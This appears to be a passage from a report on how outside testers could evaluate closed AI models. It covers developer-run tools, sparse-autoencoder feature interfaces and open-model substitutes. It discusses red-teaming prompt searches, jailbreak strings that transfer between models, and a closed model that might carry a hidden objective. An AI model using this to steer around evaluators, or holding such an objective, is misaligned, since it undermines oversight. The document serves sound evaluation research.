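| OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators | Not settled in October 2026 | Not settled in October 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of closed models | No public case by January 2026 | No public case by January 2026 |
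| METR's earlier reviews and tests, as METR summarises them | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |

### Letting the developer run the tester's tool

A tester without direct access can ask the developer to run the analysis. In one proposal that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors build their tools using mock versions of the model and data, then submit the tools for the developer to run on the real ones. Feedback-guided search would work under this arrangement only if the tester could submit the whole loop, including the prompt writer and the judge, because the search uses the result of each run to choose the next prompt.

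The tester would be unable to adjust the tool to the real model. Coverage criteria are sensitive to such adjustments, as the conflicting neuron-coverage results on Llama-2-7b-chat showed. A tester who chose a threshold on a mock model could easily get a saturated score from the real one and have to start again.

The tester would also have to trust that the developer ran the tool on the right model and returned all the results. The developer would see the test prompts too, and could train the model to handle them. The EU regulation addresses the exposure of prompts for the Commission, which can require a company to switch off any logging that would record its tests. Private evaluators would have to negotiate this themselves.

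### An interface that returns only features

A developer could instead train a dictionary on its own model and return a list of active features for each prompt a tester sends. Testers could then measure feature coverage without training a dictionary themselves.

How much the interface reveals about the hidden state depends on whether the developer also shares the feature directions. In the toy example from the introduction to sparse autoencoders, the hidden state was (3.1, 1, 2.9, 1), and the two active features had strengths of 4 and 2. A tester who knows the directions can multiply each by its strength and add the results to get (3, 1, 3, 1), which is close to the full hidden state. Without the directions, the tester has only two numbers and two labels, and has to trust that the labels are right.

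A coverage search could work with even less access. For each prompt, the tester needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether it activated a feature that no earlier prompt had activated. For 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, those answers would take up 1.25 kilobytes, while the hidden states of a single layer would take up about 8 gigabytes. But a tester with only these answers couldn't tell whether a new feature concerned a dangerous topic, such as weapons, or a harmless one.

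An interface that exposes only sparse-autoencoder features omits the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and testers would be unable to train probes on the raw hidden states. Without gradients, testers could rank prompts by how strongly they activate a feature but couldn't tell which words to change. The developer would also choose the feature dictionary and might leave out harmful features.

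### Substituting an open model

Testers don't need anyone's permission to search for prompts on an open-weight model and then try them on a closed one. On the open-weight model, they can read every activation, compute gradients and check feature labels against real text. Public sparse autoencoders, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, make this easier. Gemma Scope covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

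The attack strings that transferred to GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the toxicity study by Li and colleagues, are some evidence that results carry over between models, but both involve kinds of harm that many models share. Testing an open model can't reveal a fault that comes from the closed model's own training, such as a hidden objective that its developer introduced by accident. The coverage score would also describe the open model rather than the closed one. If only the open model recognised a harmful request, its features wouldn't show that the closed model had failed to recognise it.

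A tester who can't see a closed model's internals could still run its answers through an open model and examine the open model's sparse-autoencoder features, as Jiang and colleagues did with their reader model. This can reveal unusual patterns in the text, but it can't detect when a prompt nearly overcame the closed model's refusal.

Researchers could measure what is lost by substituting an open model's features for a closed model's, without access to any closed model. They would take two open-weight models, treat one as closed, and search it for faults in three ways, using the same number of queries each time. The first search would follow that model's own features, the second would follow the other model's features, and the third would use no internal signal. If the first search found many more distinct faults than the second, evaluators would have a concrete reason to ask companies for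 activations. If the two did equally well, a public feature dictionary would be enough for that kind of fault.
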